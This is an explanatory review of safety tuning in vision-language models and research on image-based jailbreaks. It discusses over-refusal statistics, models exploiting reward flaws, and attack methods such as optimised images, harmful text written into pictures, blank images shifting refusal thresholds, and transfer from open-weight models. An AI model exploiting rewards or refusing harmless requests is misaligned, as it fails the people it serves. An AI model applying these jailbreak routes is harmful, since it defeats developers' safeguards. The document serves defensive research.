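# Alignment techniques for multimodal large language models and their limits against jailbreak attacks

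## What a multimodal model is and what alignment tuning does

A multimodal large language model accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text, and answers in text. Models that take only images and text are called vision-language models, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the most widely studied kind. People use them to read documents and charts, ask about photographs and operate software from screenshots. After the main training, developers use alignment tuning to make the model helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from the model despite this tuning.

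Developers worked out most refusal training techniques on text-only models. Refusals learned from text may fail when part of a request is in an image, and an attacker may be able to use the image itself to jailbreak the model. How serious these problems are depends on how images enter the model and whether it was trained on images before or after it was trained to refuse.

A harmless invented example can stand in for the harmful ones. A bookshop runs an assistant that looks at customers' photographs and answers questions about books. Its developers have trained it never to reveal how a detective novel ends, but it should answer everything else.

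### From photograph to answer

Suppose a customer sends a shop's assistant a photo of a novel's cover and asks, "Who wrote this?" The assistant is built like LLaVA-1.5, a small open model whose design recurs throughout the safety research. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

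The image encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. For each patch it produces a vector (a list of numbers) with 1,024 entries. The connector, which many papers call a projector or adapter, is a small two-layer network that turns each of these vectors into one with 4,096 entries, according to the dimensions in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The language model stores a vector of this same size for every token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word. It receives the customer's question as a short sequence of these vectors, together with the 576 image vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from Alibaba, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context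 like the embedding of any other token.

*Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives a compact notation for all this. Let $I$ be the image, $T$ the typed text, $E_v$ the image encoder, $f$ the connector and $E_t$ the table of word vectors. The language model receives

$$Z = [\,f(E_v(I)),\; E_t(T)\,]$$

and produces its answer one token at a time, with probabilities

$$p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_l).$$

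Here $o_l$ is the token at position $l$ of the answer, $h_l$ is the model's internal state at that position, and $W_o$ converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the row and repeats until it has written the author's name.

The model generates a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't give away the ending" as a string of tokens, like any other output, without a separate mechanism for refusing. It produces this string when training has made it the probable continuation of $Z$. Because $Z$ includes the image vectors, they can make the refusal more or less probable.

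Newer models keep the three parts but change the details. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector. The model accepts images at their original resolution, so a large photograph yields more vectors than a small one. It also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Video requires few added components. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that runs video frames through the same encoder it uses for images, in groups of four, and averages them before the connector.

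### Models without a separate encoder

An early-fusion model processes image and text tokens together from the start of its training and has no ready-made image encoder. The early-fusion models in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) are single networks in which one linear layer converts raw image patches into vectors. Meta's Chameleon instead uses a tokeniser to turn each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed set of 8,192, and these tokens share a vocabulary with the text tokens (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*).

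Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch and found that the two designs performed about equally well, with early fusion slightly ahead at small computing budgets. The practical appeal of the three-part design is that a developer can add vision to a finished language model at low cost.

The term "early fusion" has a second, confusing meaning. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses it for timing, where images enter from the first step of pretraining but the model keeps its image encoder. Kimi K2.5 does not fit either meaning neatly. Its developers started with a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, then mixed text and images at a constant ratio through a joint pretraining run of about 15 trillion tokens. The model has an encoder and a connector, so it is not an early-fusion model by the architectural definition.

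The stage at which images enter training measurably affects performance. With models of up to 3.5 billion parameters and a fixed amount of data, Liew and colleagues found that mixing images in early preserves performance on text, while adding them late favours vision. The Kimi Team found early mixing better for both. With images as 10 per cent of the data from the start, their test model scored 65.7 on reading text in pictures and 45.5 on textual knowledge, against 61.5 and 43.1 when images came late and made up half the data. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Liew and colleagues measured vision by prediction error and report that lower error did not bring better scores on vision benchmarks. Neither team measured refusal in these experiments. Timing still matters for safety because it determines whether a model has processed images before it learns what to refuse.

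### The usual order of training

In the LLaVA line of models, training starts with language pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. It does not learn to refuse requests at this stage. A bookshop's model, for example, would learn the endings of many detective novels during pretraining, and a jailbreak would later draw on that knowledge. In the next step, text alignment, the model trains on conversations and learns to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Most of a vision-language model's safety comes from this step, which uses only text examples.

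The next step is to train the connector. For the first LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with 595,000 image-caption pairs while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They compare the step to training a visual tokeniser for a fixed language model. Because the language model's parameters don't change, its answers to text-only requests, including its refusals, don't change either. But the model can now also receive input through images, and the connector that processes them was trained on captions that contained no refusals.

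Visual instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer questions about pictures. The LLaVA developers used 158,000 examples that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the images. These included 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning problems. All three types train the model to answer. This stage also changes the language model's own parameters, which can weaken refusals it learned earlier. For LLaVA-1.5, the team used 558,000 examples to train the connector and 665,000 for instruction tuning, and the whole process took about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. This low computing requirement helps explain why academic groups could build and attack so many such models.

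The last step, multimodal safety training, trains the model on images paired with requests it should refuse, ideally alongside similar-looking requests it should answer. Published recipes often omit this step. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarises the standard curriculum as encoder pretraining, connector alignment, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, with no separate safety stage. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens in four pretraining stages, then fine-tuned it on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only, before distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning. Their filters discard question-and-answer pairs that could generate harmful content, but none of the stages is devoted to safety. Such filtering keeps a model from imitating bad answers but gives it little practice in refusing bad requests.

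Training on text alone may also improve how a model handles images. After joint pretraining, the Kimi Team fine-tuned their model on text only and found that this activated its visual reasoning and tool use, while adding visual examples made it generalise worse. They think joint pretraining had already linked text and images. But the model sometimes ignored the image until they added reinforcement learning on visual tasks. The behaviours that carried over were skills such as counting and locating objects, and whether refusal carries over in the same way would need to be tested separately.

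### Three ways to teach a model what to answer

Supervised fine-tuning is training on example answers. Developers pair requests with the answers they want and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a target answer $X_a$, given an image $X_v$ and an instruction $X_{\text{instruct}}$, as a product over its $L$ tokens:

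$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the image and everything before it. Connector training and visual instruction tuning both maximise this quantity, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but differ in which parameters they update. The objective has no term for safety, so the model can learn caution only from the examples. The bookshop's developers would include questions about endings answered with polite refusals, along with plenty of ordinary questions answered normally. The method is simple and needs fairly few resources, but the model sees only good answers and gets no direct signal about what makes an answer bad.

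Preference training supplies that signal. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on such pairs. In one pair for the bookshop, the preferred answer declines to name the murderer and suggests another book by the same author, while the rejected answer names the murderer. In another, the preferred answer names the author and the rejected one refuses to. The second pair matters as much as the first, because without it the model can meet the training objective by refusing more often in general. An and colleagues note that the data can also take the form of rankings, scores or written critiques.

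Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model using a separate reward model. Developers first train the reward model on human comparisons until it can score answers nobody has rated. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it began. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a newer one that compares several answers to the same request. Because the language model trains on its own answers, it can encounter situations that no annotator wrote down. An and colleagues note that sampling these answers takes more computation, and warn that a model can exploit flaws in the reward to score highly with answers people would not want. They also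 describe a "see-saw" effect, in which developers improve mathematics, coding and safety in separate runs and a gain in one tends to weaken the others. Later training on unrelated skills can therefore make a model less safe.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

If a customer finds a combination of photograph and wording that makes the assistant reveal the murderer's name, the customer has jailbroken it. Li and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from the older kind of adversarial attack, which makes a model give a wrong output. In this example, the name may be correct, but the developers trained the assistant to withhold it.

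An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, which anyone can have if the model is open-weight. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading the answers, which is all the bookshop's website allows. Li and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

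An attacker with only black-box access to the shop's assistant can download a similar open-weight model that follows the same rule about endings. If the attacker finds a picture that makes the downloaded model (the source) reveal endings, and the same picture also works on the shop's assistant (the target), the attack has transferred. A picture that makes the source reveal the ending of every novel in the shop may still have no effect on the target.

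The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden answer. If a tester asks about 100 novels and gets 30 endings, the rate is 30 per cent. The rate also depends on who judges the replies and how many attempts are allowed. An assistant might reply that "someone in the family" did it, or confidently name the wrong person. A judge who has read the book would reject both replies, while one who only checks that there is no apology would count them as successes. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance and the tester allows three, the expected rate is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent, for the same assistant and the same attack. Rates from studies with different judges or different numbers of attempts are therefore not directly comparable.

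Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the assistant declines a harmless request, such as a question about who wrote the book. An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is of no use to the shop. Developers can often reduce the attack success rate by lowering the refusal threshold, the level of apparent risk at which the model starts to refuse, but the model then refuses more innocent questions from customers. An attack success rate published without an over-refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how good a defence is.

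### Why an image is an unusual input

Typed text is discrete, so even the smallest edit changes at least a fragment of a word. An image at LLaVA-1.5's resolution is close to continuous, because it contains 338,688 colour values (336 by 336 pixels in three colours), each typically with 256 possible levels. Someone can change all of these values slightly without a human viewer noticing, and the changes still affect the 576 vectors. With white-box access, they can also compute how such changes affect the probability of a chosen answer. A picture made using this computation is called an optimised image. A content-based attack instead relies on what the picture shows, including any text in it, and needs no access to the model's internals. A tokeniser like Chameleon's complicates the computation because it rounds every patch to one of 8,192 entries, but the input pixels can still be adjusted just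 as finely.

Images also take up far more of the input than a short question does. "Who wrote this?" is only a handful of tokens, so in LLaVA-1.5 the photograph supplies about 99 per cent of the vectors that the language model processes. According to An and colleagues, high-resolution images, long documents and videos can take up hundreds, thousands or even millions of tokens. Typed text can only produce vectors from the model's fixed table, but a connector can output points in the 4,096-dimensional space that match no entry in that table, and text alignment did not train the model on such inputs.

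Finally, a picture can contain writing, and developers work hard to make models read it. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team collected 30 million images of text and synthesised about 30 million more in additional languages. This training lets a model read a menu or a contract. It also lets a customer photograph a handwritten question about the ending instead of typing it, and a filter that inspects only typed text will miss it. Sometimes the image and the text are each harmless alone but not in combination. For example, a photograph of a novel's cast list and the question "Which of these people did it?" together amount to a request for the culprit's name, which the assistant should not reveal.

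## Why refusal learned from text carries over only partly to images

Adding vision to a language model that already refuses harmful requests can weaken those refusals in two ways. Visual instruction tuning can make the model less likely to refuse even text-only requests. An attached image also changes the model's activations, even when its parameters are unchanged. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the tuned model without an image.

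### What visual training erodes

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, ran this test on several language models and the vision-language models built from them. One of their test sets, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to shoot a photo. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside the smaller LLaVA-1.5, answered 9.5 per cent of the unsafe questions before visual instruction tuning and 26.5 per cent afterwards. The share of safe questions it answered also rose, from 74.0 to 91.2 per cent, so the model had become more likely to answer both kinds. The team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, which is a crude measure but the same for both models.

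Part of the cause was the training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set, a tiny share. After retraining without them, the model still answered 22.5 per cent of the unsafe questions, more than twice Vicuna's rate. In the 13-billion-parameter version, cleaning the data lowered the rate from 10.0 to 6.5 per cent, close to the original language model's 5.5. But a simple text jailbreak still worked on 63.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 49.8 per cent for the original language model.

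In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) added vision to Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned for safety. They trained it on LLaVA's data after removing everything that a text classifier or an image filter flagged, but the model still became much less safe. The average attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. The model also refused fewer of XSTest's safe questions, down from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent, while its scores on general language tasks barely changed. Layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, changed substantially during training. They are a plausible site of the damage, although the comparison cannot show that these changes caused it. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also reports more harmful answers after visual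 instruction tuning, in three open models built on different language models.

A tuned model can also refuse a typed request and then answer it once someone attaches an image. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) report in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* that even a blank or irrelevant picture can be enough. The model's parameters are the same with and without the picture, so forgotten training cannot explain the change. Restoring the model's refusals of typed requests would therefore not be enough to fix its behaviour with images. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, trace the problem to a gap between representations that appears when a model processes images.

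### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

The vectors that a connector produces lie in a different region of the space from word vectors, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Yang and colleagues report that in one version of LLaVA-1.5, the distances between image vectors and text vectors are more than 30 times those between text vectors. A gap that wide could plausibly keep refusal training done on text from working on image inputs.

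To measure the gap, Yang and colleagues used the modality integration rate (MIR), which compares the two sets of vectors at every layer of the language model:

$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\; \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big).$$

Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the image and text vectors at layer $k$, $\alpha_k$ puts them on a common scale, and $\omega$ discards outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far apart two sets of vectors are by comparing their averages and spreads. A higher MIR means a wider gap between the image and text vectors.

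The team calculated MIR for five open models, including versions of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. They then gave each model 750 harmful requests with related pictures from a web search and had a judge model label the answers. Models with wider gaps after fine-tuning tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The gap measured straight after connector training had a correlation of 0.78 with the unsafe rate and 0.93 with the gap after fine-tuning. The 0.93 correlation suggests that connector training largely determines the size of the gap. The two correlations with the unsafe rate are weak evidence, because with five models a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The models also differ in their data and training, either of which could affect safety directly.

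A better test is to narrow the gap in one model and see whether it becomes safer. The team's method, REGAP, adds a penalty during connector training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert f_a^v - f_b^t \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary captioning objective. The second is the average squared distance between each of the $m$ image vectors and each of the $n$ text vectors in an example, and $\alpha$ keeps it from outweighing the first. The training data contains no refusals or safety examples, so any gain in safety has to come from the position of the vectors.

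REGAP lowered LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate across seven sets of harmful image-and-text requests from 50.4 to 44.8 per cent. The text-only language model scored 12.4 per cent, so REGAP closed about 15 per cent of the gap between them. It helped most with the web pictures, where the rate fell from 68.3 to 52.0 per cent. On FigStep, which puts the harmful instruction into the picture as writing, the rate hardly moved (59.0 to 58.8). ShareGPT4V improved more, from 39.5 to 30.6 per cent on average, and its rate fell on FigStep as well. MiniGPT-4 fell from 54.4 to 30.1 per cent on three of the sets, but its result is harder to interpret because the team trained it on incomplete data and it could not follow instructions on the remaining benchmarks. REGAP also lowered LLaVA's general ability by about one point on average across ten benchmarks.

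Applying the penalty during instruction tuning instead barely helped, and the unsafe rate on the web pictures was still 67.0 per cent. This fits the finding that the gap forms early. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the gap contributes to unsafe answers, at least in these older models, but most of LLaVA's unsafe answers remained after REGAP narrowed the gap.

Distance alone also doesn't explain why the model becomes more willing to answer. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the direction in which an image shifts the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes the input). They made a text-only version of each request by replacing its image with a caption, so that the two versions had similar content. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe requests from unsafe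 ones using the activations at the end of the input.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a probe that classified requests as safe or unsafe from the model's internal state was right about 90 per cent of the time on text but only about 65 per cent on requests with images. A probe trained on text and applied to requests with images classified about 70 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. The more closely the shift an image caused in the internal state matched the direction from "unsafe" to "safe", the more often the model answered, and even blank images shifted the state in that direction. Zou and colleagues call this safety perception distortion. Later tests on a wider range of models did not find that attaching an image makes vision-language models more permissive across the board, which suggests that the distortion is not general.

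### Safety neurons for text and for images

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful text also make it refuse harmful images. They studied ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six were existing language models to which developers had attached a vision encoder, and four were released as natively multimodal models.

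The effect of an image on refusal is hard to measure because a request always comes with some text. If both the picture and the question are harmful, a refusal could be a response to either. The benchmark VISAFE-EVAL, built from 472 harmful requests, addresses this by combining eight image conditions with three kinds of typed text. The image conditions include no image, a blank image, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request written out as an image. The text is the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed neutral instruction asking how to carry out the activity in the image. With the neutral instruction, only the image can make the request harmful. GPT-4o judges whether each reply is a refusal.

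| Model | Harmful text, no image | Neutral text, harmful scene | Neutral text, harmful writing in image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
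| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Refusal rates for harmful scenes ranged from 10.4 to 93.4 per cent, and every model refused more often when the image contained harmful writing. Li and colleagues think this is because the models read the words and treat them much like typed text. Some of the difference may also arise because the scenes convey harm less clearly than writing does. Even so, the worst results were poor. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused about four in five typed requests but only about one in ten of the corresponding scenes.

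To find out what produces these refusals, the team searched the language-model part of each network for safety neurons. In this study, a neuron is a single number at one position in one layer, and each model has roughly a million candidates. The team first looked for neurons whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Labelling requests by the model's behaviour helped to avoid selecting neurons that merely detect a topic, such as weapons. This left about 2,000 candidates per model.

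A neuron may be active during refusals without causing them. The team therefore held each of the strongest candidates, one at a time, at its average value for safe requests while the model processed 250 harmful ones. They counted a candidate as a safety neuron if the probability of starting the reply with a refusal fell by significantly more than it did for a comparison group of 300 other neurons. Because networks can also compensate for a silenced neuron by using others, the researchers silenced all the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice. The first round alone would have missed 22 to 62 per cent of the eventual total.

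For text, this procedure found 48 to 130 neurons per model (88 on average), at most about 0.01 per cent of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate benchmark. General knowledge scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. In some models, though, silencing the neurons mainly changed the wording of responses. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, often still refused but without the standard refusal phrases.

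For images, the same procedure found between zero and nine neurons per model, even though it also covered another type of component. The search used 2,417 harmful images and as many safe ones, all with the neutral instruction. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90 per cent of the harmful images by a keyword count, yet none of its neurons passed the test. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also had none, but it refused so few of the images that the search had few refusals to work from. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing the single visual neuron cut refusals by 40 points on images similar to those used in the search but had no effect on VISAFE-EVAL. Such neurons probably respond to a recurring feature of the image collection rather than to harm in general.

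Silencing the text neurons reduced refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 points on average, and refusals when the harm was only in the picture by 20 points. Refusal training from text therefore reaches images to some extent, through the same neurons. Silencing the visual neurons changed refusals of harmful typed requests by about one point on average. For harmful pictures, it raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others.

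Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study if a model spreads information about visual harm across many of them. The team therefore also looked for directions (weighted combinations of many neurons) that best separated harmful inputs from safe ones, then removed the strongest and measured how much refusals fell. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 53. The team concludes that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50.

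The direction result is less well supported than the neuron counts. "About five" is where the effect on text stops growing, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that effect is very small. Removing fifty random directions also lowered refusals of images by 25 points. After subtracting these random effects, most of the growth between five and fifty directions disappears, and the net effect rises only from 22 to 28 points. The team published this random comparison for only one model. All four models where they could measure the visual side belong to the Qwen-VL family, whereas the imbalance in neuron counts appears across six families.

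Li and colleagues also searched only the language model. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safe and unsafe inputs are already partly separated inside the vision encoder, and that changing activations in its early layers can make a model more or less likely to refuse. Li and colleagues' description of visual safety as "diffuse" therefore applies only to the language model, where they found no compact set of neurons responsible for it.

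### A blank image and the refusal threshold

A picture of a harmful scene differs from plain text both in what it shows and in being an image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, isolated the effect of being an image by attaching a plain white image to typed requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models from nine families. They ran five of the models both with and without reasoning, which gave 22 settings. Each setting received 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without the image.

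If an image makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the model may have become worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer any request. The design needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones to distinguish these explanations. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions, can separate them using the refusal rates for both kinds of request.

The method treats each request as having some level of apparent risk for the model, which refuses when that level is above a bar. The levels for harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Then

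$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The separation $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is larger when the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The refusal threshold $c$ is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centres. A higher $c$ means a request has to seem riskier before the model refuses it.

The Clean version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zong and colleagues trained without the flagged harmful examples, shows how this works. With text alone it refused 61.8 per cent of the harmful requests and 20.9 per cent of the harmless ones:

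$$z(0.618) \approx 0.30,\quad z(0.209) \approx -0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d' \approx 1.11,\quad c \approx 0.25.$$

With the blank image it refused 29.3 and 4.8 per cent:

$$z(0.293) \approx -0.54,\quad z(0.048) \approx -1.66 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d' \approx 1.12,\quad c \approx 1.10.$$

Refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half because the model became much more permissive towards both harmful and harmless requests. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by $d'$, barely changed.

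The same formulas help to explain the damage from visual instruction tuning. For Vicuna-7B, the XSTest results of Zong and colleagues give a $d'$ of 1.95 before visual training and 1.98 after it, while $c$ rises from about −0.33 to 0.36. In the study's two other pairs of models, $c$ also rises clearly and $d'$ changes by less than 0.2. On this test, then, the main effect of visual training was to make the models less ready to refuse.

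In the blank-image experiment, the refusal threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, of which ten became stricter and seven more permissive. The Clean LLaVA model had the largest fall in refusals of harmful requests, at 32.5 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter by the most, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent. In the 14 settings where refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, they always moved in the same direction. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3 per cent of the replies and gave nearly the same shifts.

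Some models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the blank image, $d'$, which measures this ability, fell clearly in eight settings and rose in three. Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests dropped from 48.2 to 23.8 per cent while its refusals of harmless ones stayed at about 4 per cent, so most of its problem was a reduced ability to distinguish the two.

The stricter models contradict the idea that an image always makes a request seem safer. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) had already reported that a white image raised refusals of safe instructions to nearly 50 per cent in a model fine-tuned on images for safety. The architecture does not determine the direction of the change either. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter by 0.52 and the Thinking version looser by 0.54, and a LLaVA-1.5 model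 with safety examples mixed into its training became stricter while the Clean one became looser. This suggests that the later stages of training matter, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser.

The image's content made little difference to the overall pattern. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a single everyday photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image. Smaller images also usually produced most of the effect. To check whether the model was simply reacting to a longer input, the team tried neutral filler text of the same length as the image. This comparison was possible in 15 of the settings where the blank image had a clear effect. In 11 of them, the filler had a much smaller or opposite effect. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so length may be the cause there.

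In most settings the image came after the typed request. These models process input from left to right, so a later image cannot change how the model has already encoded the request. It can only affect the positions that follow, where the model forms its answer. The team tested this by blocking these positions from accessing the image. MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9 per cent of harmful requests with text alone, 67.9 per cent with the image and 96.0 per cent with the image blocked. Blocking partly reversed the image's effect in three other models, and the result for a fifth was unclear.

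In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers took the image's average effect on the model's state at the last input position, just before the model starts to answer, and added it to the same position in 100 harmless text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, while a random change of the same size caused no additional refusals. The actual image raised refusals to 81, so about half of its effect comes from the change at that single position.

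### Whether refusal depends on the text or the image

The two 2026 studies disagree, largely because they chose different requests. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it incorrect.

For VISAFE-EVAL, Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text. Their harmless questions came from a pool that models answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Both kinds of request are far from the bar, so a moderate shift in the bar changes refusal rates little. If $c$ rises by half a unit, a refusal rate of 98 per cent falls only to about 94, while a rate of 50 per cent falls to about 31. Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests that sound risky, and their models refused from 3.5 to 87.4 per cent of them when given text alone. Many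 of those requests are close to the bar, so adding an image can change whether a model refuses.

The two studies' measurements agree quite well for the five models that appear in both. For each model, the change in refusals of harmful requests when a blank image is added differs by less than 5 points between the studies. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rose by 1.5 points in one and 1.6 in the other. However, the same model's refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose by 27 points, an effect that VISAFE-EVAL has almost no way of detecting.

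A blank image contains nothing harmful, so experiments that use one cannot test whether a model recognises harm in a picture. Li and colleagues did test this, and their finding that models refuse harmful scenes less reliably than harmful words still stands. Their data also contain evidence that adding an image can affect refusals whatever the image shows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5 per cent of the unrelated harmless questions with no image, 18.4 per cent with an ordinary photograph and 18.6 per cent with a harmful scene. The content of the image mattered more for Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 8.8 per cent with ordinary photographs and 24.8 per cent with harmful scenes.

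Refusal therefore does depend "primarily on the text" when requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but "not the image" is too strong. The text often has the larger effect on borderline requests too. In the blank-image study, Qwen3-VL-2B with no image refused 90.1 per cent of the harmful requests and 40.0 per cent of the harmless ones, a difference of 50 points. Adding a blank image raised its refusals of the harmless requests by 34 points, which is too much to ignore in a product that people use with photographs.

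These results also change how to interpret the success rate of an image jailbreak. In the Clean LLaVA model, a carefully designed picture that lowers refusals by 30 points does no better than a blank image. Researchers need to test a blank image on the same model and requests before they can attribute any further drop to the picture's content. They also need to check what the answers say, since Zhang and colleagues measured only whether a model refused.

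## Safety fine-tuning on example answers

If text-only refusal training carries over only partly to images, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on image-and-text requests it should refuse, each paired with a written refusal. In 2024 Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, the first public dataset for this purpose. The models they trained on it are now old, but much of the later work builds on VLGuard or tries to fix its faults.

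### How VLGuard works

The 2,000 training images came from five existing collections of private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, pictures of objects such as weapons, and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, first classified each picture as harmful in itself or harmless. For each harmful picture, it wrote one question and a refusal that explained why. For each harmless picture, it wrote an ordinary question with an ordinary answer and a forbidden question with a refusal. In the bookshop example, the same photograph of a cover would appear once with "Who wrote this?" and the author's name, and once with "Who is the murderer?" and a polite refusal.

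About half the images are harmful (977 according to the paper's text, 1,023 according to its table). The images are paired with questions to make roughly 3,000 pairs, two-thirds of which end in a refusal. The harmless images teach the model to attend to the question, because the right answer depends on it. The harmful images never appear with a question the model should answer, so the model can learn to refuse based on the image alone.

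Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of two errors, which Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write as

$$\ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of harmful requests with their refusals, $D_r$ is a set of harmless requests with ordinary answers, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to $D_r$. The trained parameters $\theta$ are mainly those of the language model. Zong and colleagues either updated all of them or used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead and needs fewer computing resources. The image encoder stayed frozen, so it turned each picture into the same vectors as before, and training could change only how the rest of the model used them.

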